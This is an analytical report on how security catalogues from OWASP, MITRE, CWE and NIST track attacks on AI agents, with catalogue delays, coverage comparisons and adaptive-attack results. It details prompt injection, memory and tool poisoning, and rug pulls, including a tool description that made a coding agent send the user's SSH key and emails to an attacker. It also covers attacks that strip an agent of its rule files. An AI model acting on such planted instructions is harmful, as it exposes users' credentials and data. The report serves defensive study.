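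EN 304 223 sets out 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to retirement. It names indirect prompt injection as a threat but has no separate requirements for agents. The provision most relevant to agents covers any AI system that interacts with other systems or data sources, and it requires developers and operators to assess the risk of the permissions they give the system and grant only those it needs. An auditor could apply that to an agent today, though two auditors might disagree about which permissions a particular agent needs.

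The third text, a cybersecurity standard called prEN 18282, would have the most legal force. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing it to support the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, resist attacks. Once the European Commission accepts such a standard and publishes a reference to it, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

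The Commission wanted the standards for the Act by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that date. In October 2025 they agreed to publish the delayed standards straight after a successful first vote, without the usual second one. In November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready. Under the proposal, the rules for uses such as recruitment would apply by December 2027 at the latest. The cyber security standard was still in draft at the end of 2025.

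The Act is less likely to go out of date than a detailed standard. It names data poisoning and a few other attacks, but it also covers inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A regulator could reasonably apply that phrase to prompt injection, which the Act never mentions. But such a broad phrase gives engineers almost no guidance on what to build.

### Is the delay worth it?

OWASP's identifier LLM06 changed its meaning between editions. A formal process should prevent this by keeping terms stable, but NIST's record is mixed. Its taxonomy has had three document numbers since 2020, and the switch from "AI" to "super intelligence" means readers now have to search for both terms.

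Fairness is a stronger argument for public comment. NIST's guidance isn't binding, but Pillsbury notes that it often influences procurement and what regulators expect from the firms they supervise. Companies that may have to follow a text should be able to object to it first, and their comments can correct mistakes, as public comments did with the Cyber AI Profile. A standard with legal force, such as the one for the AI Act, can hardly do without a public process.

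But the delays add up when one document depends on another. Under NIST's method, an attack needs an entry in the taxonomy before the staff can match it with controls. The project's page still names the 2025 edition as a source, and that edition has very little on agents. Since the agent overlay comes last, the new index may be ready in time for NIST to use it there. That would improve the overlay, but NIST would then also have to finish the index before the overlay.

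The delay matters less for general principles than for lists of attacks, which go out of date much faster. Least privilege, for example, was established practice long before anyone built an AI agent, and it limits the damage from attacks that nobody has described yet. NIST seems to recognise the problem. In June, NIST (2026) used a mathematical proof by the taxonomy's lead author to argue for continuous monitoring and updating of AI defences, which is hard to reconcile with a new edition every year or two. NIST can publish faster when it isn't setting out recommended practice. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) came out less than six months after the event it reports on.

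A company deploying agents can already apply the least-privilege control from the 2020 catalogue. But it has to decide for itself how narrow the permissions should be for an agent that reads email from strangers, and its auditor has no agreed standard for judging that decision.

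## How long new attack classes take to reach the catalogues

OWASP listed four well-known attack classes one to nine months after they were first described publicly, and MITRE's ATLAS listed them after three to 16 months. The four are indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning, tool poisoning and malicious skills (add-on packages that give an agent new abilities). MITRE's list of weaknesses and NIST's taxonomy were slower, and at the start of 2026 both still lacked entries for three of the four.

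### What counts as an entry

An entry counts here if it describes where the attacker puts the malicious content and how that content reaches the agent, even if the entry uses a different name for the attack. A broader category that could include the attack but doesn't describe it does not count.

A looser rule for what counts as coverage would remove most of the delay. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which first described tool poisoning, calls it "a specialized form of indirect prompt injections". OWASP and MITRE had both listed indirect prompt injection since 2023, so under the looser rule they covered tool poisoning before anyone had described it. That level of detail may be enough for a manager who only needs to know that outside text can hijack an agent.

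A single entry covering both hostile content and malicious tool descriptions is not good enough for a developer, because the defences differ. Filtering emails and web pages does nothing about a malicious tool description, which the agent loads when it connects to the tool. Locking a tool to the description that the user approved prevents later tampering, but it won't stop a hostile email. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes a similar argument for its own list of 38 threats to MCP. Its point about defences holds, but it overstates the gap in existing frameworks, since its review covers ATT&CK but not ATLAS, which already had entries on poisoned tools.

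Searching the catalogues for an attack's name is also unreliable. MITRE added a technique called *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* in March 2026, but its early wording covers only "compromising benign tools already integrated into the agent's environment". Invariant Labs had used a tool that was malicious from the start. MITRE covered that case in a separate entry, *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, about two months before the March entry.

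### The delays for four attack classes

The table gives the date of the first entry, with the delay in months in brackets. A plus sign means the delay was at least that long.

| Attack class | First public description | OWASP | ATLAS | CWE | NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | August 2023 (5) | October 2023 (8) | November 2024 (21) | January 2024 (10) |
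| Memory poisoning | May 2024 | February 2025 (9) | September 2025 (16) | None by April 2026 (23+) | November 2026 at the earliest (30+) |
| Tool poisoning | April 2025 | December 2025 (8) | January 2026 (10) | None by April 2026 (13+) | November 2026 at the earliest (19+) |
| Malicious skills | October 2025 | December 2025 (1) | January 2026 (3) | None by April 2026 (6+) | November 2026 at the earliest (12+) |

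The starting dates are the most debatable part of the table. It dates memory poisoning from May 2024, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that outside content could plant false memories in ChatGPT. But Greshake and colleagues had already tried an injection that stored itself in an assistant's memory in their February 2023 paper describing indirect prompt injection. Starting from that paper would raise the ATLAS delay for memory poisoning from 16 months to 31.

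The starting date for malicious skills also depends on how they are classified. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko described prompt injection through skill files in October 2025, soon after Anthropic introduced skills for its Claude models. If a skill is considered a new kind of plugin, the starting date is 2023.

The ATLAS dates come from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's data file, which records when MITRE created each entry. These dates can be wrong by a month or so. For example, the file dates one form of prompt injection to 4 November 2025, but MITRE had already listed it in the September release notes.

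OWASP first listed memory poisoning in a taxonomy of threats to agents, not in a ranked list. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) dates the start of that series of documents to February 2025. Memory poisoning reached the ranked list in December, along with a supply chain entry that covers malicious tools. The table also counts the supply chain entry for skills, because a malicious skill reaches an agent in much the same way as a malicious tool, though a stricter reader could leave that cell empty.

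The NIST dates for the last three classes are the earliest possible dates. The 2025 edition of the taxonomy had no entry for these classes, so the November 2026 draft is the first edition that could include them.

The CWE column has gaps partly because CWE catalogues weaknesses rather than attacks. In April 2026, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* listed only four specific to AI: altered inputs that fool a recognition system, unchecked output from generative AI, prompt injection, and unsafe model settings. MITRE notes that most research describes attacks, while a CWE entry has to describe the insecure behaviour that makes an attack possible. Many flaws in AI products also turn out to be ordinary software weaknesses.

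An older catalogue entry can therefore partly cover a new attack. In November 2026 the vulnerability database VulDB published a record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source agent with a prompt injection flaw in its memory code. VulDB cited two weaknesses, prompt injection and the much older problem of accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. Together these describe memory poisoning reasonably well, although someone searching for the attack by name wouldn't find it.

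### Tool poisoning, from first description to catalogue

Invariant Labs, a company that sells security tools for agents, published the attack on 1 April 2025. Its researchers wrote a tool that adds two numbers and connected it through MCP to Cursor, a popular coding agent. In the tool's description, they told the model to read two files on the user's computer before using the tool, then pass their contents to it in an extra input called "sidenote". One file held settings that often include passwords for other connected services, and the other held the user's private SSH key, which can give access to remote servers. In the description, they also told the model to distract the user with an explanation of the mathematics.

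Cursor followed the instructions. It asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window hid most of the input, including the key.

In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted email tool and a malicious one of their own. In the malicious tool's description, they claimed that all emails had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. Cursor then sent the user's emails to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent never had to call the malicious tool. Invariant Labs also warned of a "rug pull", in which the owner of a tool changes its description after users have approved it.

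These experiments show that the attack is possible, but Invariant Labs tested only one agent and gave no success rates. The wider warning is based on how MCP works. Any agent that passes tool descriptions to its model without checking them is exposed to some degree.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2025 | Invariant Labs describes tool poisoning |
| 11 April 2025 | Invariant Labs releases a scanner for it |
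| September 2025 | A malicious update to an MCP email tool copies users' emails to an attacker |
| 9 December 2025 | OWASP covers poisoned tools in its agentic list |
| Late January 2026 | MITRE adds ATLAS entries on publishing and using poisoned tools |
| 30 March 2026 | MITRE adds AI Agent Tool Poisoning, with a narrow definition |
| 31 July 2026 | MITRE broadens the definition and adds three sub-techniques |

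Other specialists responded within days. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", called the problems with MCP "a huge issue" because language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a standalone tool that checks MCP installations for poisoned descriptions and rug pulls. OWASP also published cheat sheets on MCP before its ranked list.

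The email attack used the first known malicious MCP tool in real use. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS case study, the attackers first published harmless versions and waited until the package had more than 1,000 downloads a week. They then released an update that added their own address as a hidden recipient of every email. The update came more than two months before OWASP's entry and about four months before MITRE's.

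An earlier catalogue entry might not have helped much. Invariant Labs had described the rug pull in April and recommended that users lock tools to a known version. Anyone who followed that advice, and checked the new version before installing it, could have avoided the attack without any catalogue. The attackers changed the tool's code but not its description, so a scanner that read only descriptions would have missed the attack.

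MITRE made this distinction in July 2026. It rates poisoned code as "realized", meaning that attackers have used it, but poisoned descriptions only as "demonstrated" and poisoned replies from a tool as "feasible". MITRE has therefore still not linked the version that Invariant Labs demonstrated in most detail to a real attack.

### From description to deployment

A catalogue entry does not protect anyone by itself. The delay that matters to a company has three parts:

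total delay = description to entry + entry to control + control to deployment

Tool poisoning took eight months to reach OWASP's list. How much longer a company waits for a control depends on which kind it needs. OWASP's list includes recommended defences, so a company that accepts those had no further wait. A company that needs an official control was still waiting in early December 2026, 12 months after OWASP's entry, because NIST had not published its control overlay for agents. Its total wait was therefore at least 20 months, not including the time needed to deploy the control.

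There are no good figures for the third part. It probably varies widely, since a small firm can change one setting in an afternoon while a bank may have to test the change on hundreds of agents.

The people writing official guidance evidently knew about the new attacks, so most of the wait for official controls must come from drafting, consultation and the order in which NIST takes up its projects. Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy, sat on the expert review board for OWASP's list 11 months before NIST published its own draft index of attacks on agents. The organisations share staff on other documents too. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) has nine authors, seven of whom work for MITRE.

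The three parts don't have to happen in order. Invariant Labs released its scanner ten days after describing the attack, so a company that followed security research could have deployed a partial defence in April 2025. The full sequence mainly delays organisations that act only when a contract, an auditor or a regulator requires it.

### How large is the backlog?

Little's law, a result from the study of queues, gives a rough way to estimate how many attack classes are waiting for an entry. If two customers enter a shop every minute and each stays for five minutes, the shop will contain ten customers on average. In general:

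number waiting = arrival rate × average delay

The arrival rate is the number of new attack classes that researchers describe each month, and the delay is the time from a class's description to its listing in a given catalogue. Nobody has measured the arrival rate reliably, so the figures below are illustrative.

| Scenario | New classes per month | Delay in months | Classes without an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
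| Starting point | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Delay halved | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Delay halved, arrivals doubled | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Halving the time new attack classes take to reach the catalogues would halve the backlog of uncatalogued classes, but the backlog would return to its original size if researchers also found new classes twice as fast. AI tools have already helped to more than double the number of CVE records in a year, so a similar rise in new attack classes is at least plausible.

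The same calculation shows why the delays after the first entry also matter. If an entry takes 10 months, an official control another 12 and deployment another six, the total is 28 months. With one new class a month, a typical company would then have no official control in place for 28 classes. Halving the time to the first entry would reduce this only to 23, and halving the time from entry to control would reduce it to 22.

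Little's law applies only to long-run averages, and only if the catalogue can keep up with new classes. If researchers describe 18 classes a year and the staff can write up only 12, the backlog grows by six every year and the delay keeps getting longer. The calculation also leaves out classes that never get an entry, and it gives minor and serious attacks equal weight.

### How fast attackers move

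Attackers can exploit a newly disclosed flaw within hours. In March 2026 the security company Sysdig saw attacks on a serious flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, about 20 hours after the public advisory. Earlier that year VulnCheck reported that about 29% of the flaws it newly recorded as exploited in 2025 had been attacked on or before the day their CVE record appeared. That percentage excludes the many flaws that nobody exploits, so the share of all flaws attacked this quickly is lower.

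Instructions for prompt injection attacks are often public before the official record of the flaw. One CVE record under MITRE's prompt injection entry concerns REMS, the monitoring product whose assistant could reveal its hidden instructions. The flaw became public on 20 September 2026, more than seven weeks before the CVE record appeared on 11 November. The day after the record appeared, CISA noted that a working demonstration existed but that it had no evidence of real attacks.

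These are flaws in single products, and an attacker needs only one working exploit. It is fairer to compare the catalogues with the time attackers take to adopt a whole class of attack:

| Attack class | First reported use outside research | Months after first description | Compared with the ATLAS entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | September 2025 | About 6 | About 4 months earlier |
| Malicious skills | Early February 2026 | About 3 | At about the same time |
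| Memory poisoning | February 2026 | About 21 | About 5 months later |

The malicious skills were add-ons for OpenClaw that stole cryptocurrency. MITRE was investigating OpenClaw at the time, and its report of 9 February listed third-party skills as a route for injected instructions. In the memory poisoning case, Microsoft discovered that companies were planting promotional preferences in AI assistants.

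So the catalogue was late once, roughly on time once and early once, which is a better record than the comparison with single flaws suggests. But the dates show when someone reported the activity, and the first attacks may have come earlier in all three cases.

### Which catalogues have become faster?

ATLAS is the best candidate for a catalogue that can keep pace with new attacks. Its delay in adding them fell from 16 months for memory poisoning to 10 for tool poisoning and three for malicious skills, and MITRE now publishes updates every month. Cunningham and Dotter also credit MITRE's Secure AI project with adding a rapid-response capability, which MITRE used for OpenClaw.

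Monthly releases can explain only a little of this. If researchers describe an attack at a random point between two releases, the average wait is half the interval, so moving from quarterly to monthly releases cuts it from about six weeks to two. After memory poisoning was first described, MITRE published four releases without it before adding it. MITRE could have added the technique much sooner if someone had written it up, as Zenity eventually did. Outside contributors and special investigations therefore probably matter more than the release schedule.

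The release schedule had a larger effect in 2023. MITRE released an update in April, two months after Greshake and colleagues published their paper. The next update came in October, so an attack that missed the April one had to wait another six months.

OWASP was already fast in 2023, and the table doesn't clearly show that it has become faster. It took five months to list indirect prompt injection, then nine for memory poisoning and eight for tool poisoning. It listed malicious skills within one month by luck, because it was about to publish a list that it had been preparing long before anyone described the attack. But OWASP now also publishes taxonomies, guides and cheat sheets between editions of its ranked lists.

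NIST's taxonomy has become slower on these cases, though luck played a part here too. Vassilev and colleagues kept a draft open for comment for most of 2023, which gave them time to add indirect prompt injection to the final version. They finished the next edition in March 2025, days before Invariant Labs described tool poisoning. With about two years between editions, an attack class will wait about a year on average, even if NIST writes the entry immediately. CWE hasn't become faster either, since it had no entry for any of the three later classes by April 2026.

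Four cases are too few to establish a trend, and they are not independent. MITRE covered tool poisoning and malicious skills in the same month, and so did OWASP. Researchers had described malicious skills six months after tool poisoning, so the delay for skills was bound to be shorter, even if neither organisation had changed how it worked. All four classes are also well known, partly because they are in the catalogues. A table like this one is likely to leave out attacks that no catalogue has listed, which have the longest delays.

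## Which attacks the catalogues miss or divide badly

To find attacks that no catalogue lists, several teams drew up separate lists of threats in 2025 and 2026 and compared the catalogues with them. Their results suggest that all but a few known attacks on agents fit somewhere in at least one catalogue. The more common problem is that an attack fits several entries, or fits one that is too general for a defender to act on.

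### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

The most detailed comparison is in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to NIST's request for information on agent security. The paper compares 16 frameworks with a list of threats to systems in which several agents work together. Some of the frameworks are attack catalogues, and others give general guidance on managing AI risk.

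They worked in five steps:

1. They wrote a technical description of multi-agent systems, 86 chapters long.
2. They had a generative AI model propose threats to each part of these systems. It produced about 1,700.
3. A specialist in agent systems reviewed the proposals, and the team revised or removed those that were redundant, mistaken or out of scope.
4. They organised the threats into 193 main items in nine categories.
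5. They scored each framework on each item. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means a direct and specific defence.

A framework's coverage is the share of the 193 items on which it scored at least 2. The table shows seven of the 16.

| Framework | Version scored | Scored 2 or 3 | Scored 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's documents on agent security | 2025 | 65.3% | 14.5% |
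| US Department of Defense toolkit for generative AI | December 2024 | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, from Amazon Web Services staff | 2025 | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | Spring 2025 | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| AI security framework of ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency | June 2023 | 50.8% | 1.0% |
| NIST's AI risk framework and attack taxonomy | 2023 and 2025 | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| AI accountability framework of the GAO, the US government's auditor | 2021 | 40.9% | 0% |

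For all but OWASP and ATLAS, the last column is the total coverage minus the share of items that scored 2.

The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, an agent's tendency to act differently when given the same input, with an average of 1.23. Data leakage was next lowest at 1.34, and memory poisoning had the highest average, at 1.58. The five items that scored 1 in every framework are weak evidence of an important gap, because three concern two specialised planning methods and another is a catch-all group, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which no catalogue could list by name.

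### What the scores depend on

The GAO published its framework in 2021, before ChatGPT, and it contains no specific technical controls, yet it covers 40.9% of the threats by this measure. ENISA's framework scores close to ATLAS, although Nguyen and colleagues note that it has no guidance on prompt injection. A score of 2 can apparently mean only that general advice, such as advice on audit logs, would also help against an attack on agents. The last column is more useful for finding a specific defence, and there even OWASP's documents cover only about one threat in seven.

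In their abstract, Nguyen and colleagues make the opposite mistake and write that no framework covers a majority of any category. Their own scores rule this out. OWASP's documents average 2.12 on memory poisoning. If a framework scores at least 2 on k items out of n, its highest possible average is:

(3k + (n − k)) ÷ n = 1 + 2k/n

This exceeds 2 only when k is more than half of n, so OWASP must cover most of the memory poisoning items.

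The totals also depend on how finely the team divided each category. Non-determinism and data leakage, the two categories with the worst coverage, have 34 items each and together make up 35% of the list. Injection, which OWASP ranks as the top risk, has only seven items, less than 4% of the list. Non-determinism is a property of language models rather than something an attacker does, so there is little reason for a technique catalogue such as ATLAS to list it. Some of the detailed threats aren't attacks. In one, a company stores customer feedback separately for each of its 45 agents and so fails to notice that customers everywhere are unhappy about refunds.

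The way Nguyen and colleagues collected the threats probably lowered NIST's score in particular. They told the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems, so that the list wouldn't repeat NIST's publications. This kept the list focused on groups of agents, but it also removed threats that NIST already covered.

ATLAS's score was out of date when the study appeared in March 2026. The study used the spring 2025 release, and MITRE added its first large group of agent techniques in September 2025. A new comparison would probably give ATLAS a higher score.

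Other comparisons come from people promoting their own catalogue. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) rated several frameworks on seven aspects of AI security and safety, and only Cisco's own got a "Yes" on all seven. They gave ATLAS a "No" for covering tools and groups of agents, although MITRE had added techniques for misusing an agent's tools three months earlier. Shen and colleagues similarly rated their own list, MCP-38, as the only one fully specific to the Model Context Protocol. Both groups may be right about particular gaps, but their summary ratings are not a good basis for choosing a catalogue.

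### Record tampering has no entry in three catalogues

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) compared eight kinds of attack with OWASP's list for LLM applications, ATLAS and Cisco's framework. The attacks came from a two-week exercise in which 20 researchers tested live agents that had email, chat, files and memory. All but one, repudiation and record tampering, matched a category in at least one catalogue. For example, an attacker might have an agent approve a payment and then edit the log, so that investigators can't establish who ordered it.

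This gap may be smaller than it looks. Kodathala did not check OWASP's lists for agents, which are the most likely place for such an entry, and ATT&CK includes techniques for altering stored data and deleting files. The comparison also missed some matches, such as listing only Cisco as covering denial of service when OWASP's list includes Unbounded Consumption. Kodathala was presenting a security system that keeps tamper-evident records, and so had a reason to draw attention to this threat.

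Anyone who reports a missing entry should therefore name the catalogues and versions they checked. A defender who relied on Kodathala's comparison might conclude that nobody had described record tampering, even though ATT&CK contains techniques that apply to it.

### A rug pull fits several entries

Shen and colleagues list the rug pull, in which a tool changes after users have approved it, as threat MCP-16. They found that it falls into several of OWASP's agentic categories but fits none precisely. For example, the altered tool is a supply chain problem, but new instructions in its description could also hijack the agent's goal.

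The supply chain category probably fits rug pulls better than they suggest. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains rules for assigning incidents to OWASP's categories, and its supply chain rule explicitly includes a hostile or tampered update. A rug pull delivered through an update clearly qualifies, whatever else it does.

The categories still overlap often. The registry holds 487 records of real incidents, reported flaws and research demonstrations that became public between 2022 and 2026. Of these, 451 fall within the scope of OWASP's agentic list. All 451 fit at least one category, and 350 fit more than one, with an average of 2.14 categories each. The method tends to produce high counts because Kumar and colleagues added a category whenever their rules supported it. They caution against using the counts to rank risks, and their employer sells security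 products for agents. Even so, it is hard to argue from these records that OWASP's list leaves out whole kinds of attack.

The registry also includes 92 failures that no attacker triggered, 87 of which caused real harm. Catalogues built around an attacker have no obvious category for harm that an agent causes without being told to. NIST, NSA and CISA issued separate guidance on such incidents in October 2026.

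Because of this overlap, two teams could count the same incidents and produce different rankings, depending on which category they put first.

*Agents of Chaos*, a November 2026 review of attacks on agents, uses boundary rules to give each attack one main class out of eight, according to the mechanism that made the attack work. An attack belongs in the tool class if manipulating the tool's interface was decisive, and in the supply chain class if it depended on a compromised package or similar component. A rug pull carried out through a popular package could meet both conditions, so the rules reduce disagreement about how to classify attacks but don't end it.

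### Context poisoning covers very different attacks

Some AI agents run on the user's computer and keep their memory, instructions and configuration in files there. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) call these files the agent's "self-state" in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*. The agent has to update some of them in normal use, so an attacker who hijacks it can change those files with the agent's permissions. The change may look to the operating system like a routine edit by the same program to the same file.

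Chen and colleagues found that none of the catalogue entries they examined names this class of attack. They instead match it with three ATLAS entries, several ATT&CK techniques and several of OWASP's agent threats. In ATLAS, attacks on the agent's instructions go under a single entry, AI Agent Context Poisoning, whether the attacker adds a false rule to the instruction file, deletes the file, or changes its permissions so that the agent can no longer read it.

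The permissions attack shows why the entry is too broad. If the software treats an unreadable file as a missing one, the agent may start its next session without its rules. The attacker has planted nothing false, so "poisoning" is misleading, and the entry's advice to harden the agent's memory doesn't address the problem. ATT&CK has a technique for changing file permissions, but it covers all files. A defender would have to combine the two entries to recognise the attack, using ATLAS for the target and ATT&CK for the method.

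Chen and colleagues present their scheme as a more detailed breakdown of attack patterns that the catalogues already contain. That seems fair, but the missing detail matters to anyone deciding which changes to an agent's files to allow.

### The catalogues sort attacks by different criteria

Entries in different catalogues rarely match because each organisation sorts attacks in its own way. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compared 44 earlier schemes for classifying prompt injections and related attacks. NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's objectives and capabilities, and ATLAS sorts them by tactic and technique. In its latest entry on prompt injection, OWASP sorts them by how the injected text arrives, how it spreads and how the attacker encodes it. The three share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection.

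Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks only by how the attacker constructs the text to mislead the model, which gives them six classes. In one class, the text imitates the format of a more trusted source. HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw would fit there because it copied the markers that structure the model's input. Of the 1,488 categories in the 44 earlier schemes, 779 match at least one of the six classes. The other 709 describe something else, such as the attacker's goal.

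Their comparison also found a gap that is more convincing than most. One of the six classes is in ATLAS but missing from NIST and OWASP, even though three-quarters of the attack templates from a public competition used it. Competitors could adapt their attacks as they went, so the result reflects what attackers chose to do rather than what the writers of a threat list imagined. However, it comes from one competition and needs to be repeated elsewhere.

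Baek and colleagues argue that any single criterion hides how an attack moves through an agent. After reviewing 66 studies, they proposed describing each threat in four ways:

- the part of the agent or wider system that it affects
- the boundary it crosses, such as the one between the agent and an outside tool
- the security property it violates, such as confidentiality
- the type of agent on which researchers have tested it

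A threat can have several labels under each heading. The email attack from the first section would cross the boundary between the agent and outside content, affect the model's reasoning and its tools, and violate confidentiality. These labels are more informative than "prompt injection", but they have no order, so they don't show which step led to which. ATLAS's case studies show this better because they list the steps in sequence.

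The fourth heading is a useful addition because it separates threats that researchers have tested from those they have only described. Baek and colleagues examined 22 experimental studies with public code or data. Most of the evidence concerned attacks on prompts, memory and tools, usually against a single agent. They found less evidence on complex groups of agents and on attacks that exploit the relationship between people and agents. They caution that this describes the studies they selected, not the whole field. Still, it is a reason to be careful with Nguyen and colleagues' scores, because many of the threats on that list concern groups of agents, and there may be few experiments to check those scores against.

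### Broad categories last longer but say less

Damianakis and Psounis treat tool poisoning and memory poisoning as new routes for familiar kinds of text, so they have not yet needed to add a seventh class to their scheme. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) argues that just two attack classes, indirect prompt injection and the poisoning of memory and context, account for every category in OWASP's agentic list that targets an agent's own functions. It considers the remaining categories either ordinary software risks or risks that concern things outside the application.

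Categories this broad can cover many new attacks, but they hide differences that matter for defence, such as the one between a hostile email and a poisoned tool description. Detailed entries are more useful to a developer but go out of date faster. Chang and colleagues divide attacks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. They deliberately leave out the exact instructions and tools attackers use, because these are too numerous and change too quickly to be worth cataloguing. Even the levels they list need updating, and Cisco announced a second version of the framework nine months after the first. MITRE broadened its definition of AI Agent Tool Poisoning after four months.

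OWASP's Agentic Skills Top 10 is a recent list that covers only add-on packages for agents, known as skills. The text in its online repository no longer matched its white paper when *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) used the list, alongside ATLAS and OWASP's main agentic list, to study 6,309 skills from online marketplaces. The researchers had to choose one version, and another team using the other could classify the same skills differently.

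Maintainers can limit this problem by keeping a catalogue's broad categories stable and revising the detail underneath, as MITRE does with techniques and sub-techniques. They still have to decide when a new attack needs its own entry. Shen and colleagues have a good rule for this. They merge two threats that share a root cause and a point of attack, and separate them if the mechanisms differ or each needs its own defence. By that rule, tool poisoning should be separate from hostile emails, but a reworded hostile email should not get a new entry. Their own 38 threats will still need regular revision as MCP changes, because many refer to specific parts of the protocol.

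## Why defences built on known attacks fail against new ones

A company could find every attack on its agents in existing catalogues and still be unprotected, because a defence that stops the listed examples may not stop variations on them. The coverage scores in the previous section don't measure this weakness. Testing for it requires confirming that a defence stops known attacks, then trying to get past it with new ones.

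Researchers distinguish static attacks, which the attacker writes in advance and reuses unchanged, from adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises after seeing how the defended agent responds. Adaptive attacks usually succeed far more often.

### From 11% to 81% on an older model

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025, reports an early measurement made with AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack channel and a bank. In each scenario the agent starts on an ordinary task and encounters text meant to divert it to a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. CAISI's agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks.

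The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others, so an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the tasks it was written for. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the target's setup.

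CAISI also measured the effect of persistence. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.57 and k = 25, that is almost 100%. The measured figure was only 80%, so the chances must have varied a lot from case to case. An average success rate can therefore hide a dangerous task that nearly always works, or a harmless one that inflates the average.

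Anthropic has replaced this model several times since, so 81% says little about agents today.

### Why tuning to examples fails

Defences that researchers build specifically to stop these attacks also fail against new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that users write to get a model to break its own rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

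Two of the 12 defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to set trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an automated search for better wording succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Nasr and colleagues found that the same types of attack worked with or without these defences, so the defences had blocked particular strings without fixing the underlying weakness.

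Training a model on examples of attacks has a similar problem. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On a small open model, it found average success rates of 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. The paper gives two reasons: the training examples cover too few of the strategies an attacker might use, and many defences examine each piece of incoming text by itself instead of checking whether the agent is still doing the user's task.

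Checking an agent's actions against its task doesn't fully solve this either. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested DeAction, a defence that works this way, against malicious pop-ups. Adapting the attack raised its success rate from 60.9% to 88.3% on an agent that operates a computer. Adapting it made little difference on a browser agent, but only because the success rate was already 70.4%.

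Defences that limit what an agent can do, without trying to recognise attacks, may hold up better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such defence and found that an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. However, it tried only one hand-written adaptive attack.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail. Their results don't show how much effort a criminal would need to break one.

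### Adaptive attacks on current agents

Tests are more realistic when they start from real injections. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 32,187 injections from web pages that a commercial browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They replayed a sample against agents running on seven models, with 1,024 tasks for each. When an injection failed, an AI system studied the agent's response and rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in all.

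| Model running the agent | Original injection | After rewriting | After rewriting, if the attacker wanted to change data or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
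| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The static test didn't even rank the models correctly. A buyer who relied on it would have preferred Kimi K2 to Claude Sonnet 5, although Claude Sonnet 5 was by far the hardest to attack once the injections could change.

Some of the increase must come from having 64 attempts instead of one. By the formula above, 64 attempts at Kimi K2's original rate would succeed on at most about 32% of tasks, so rewriting explains most of its 95% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, above the measured 31%, so repetition alone could explain the whole increase.

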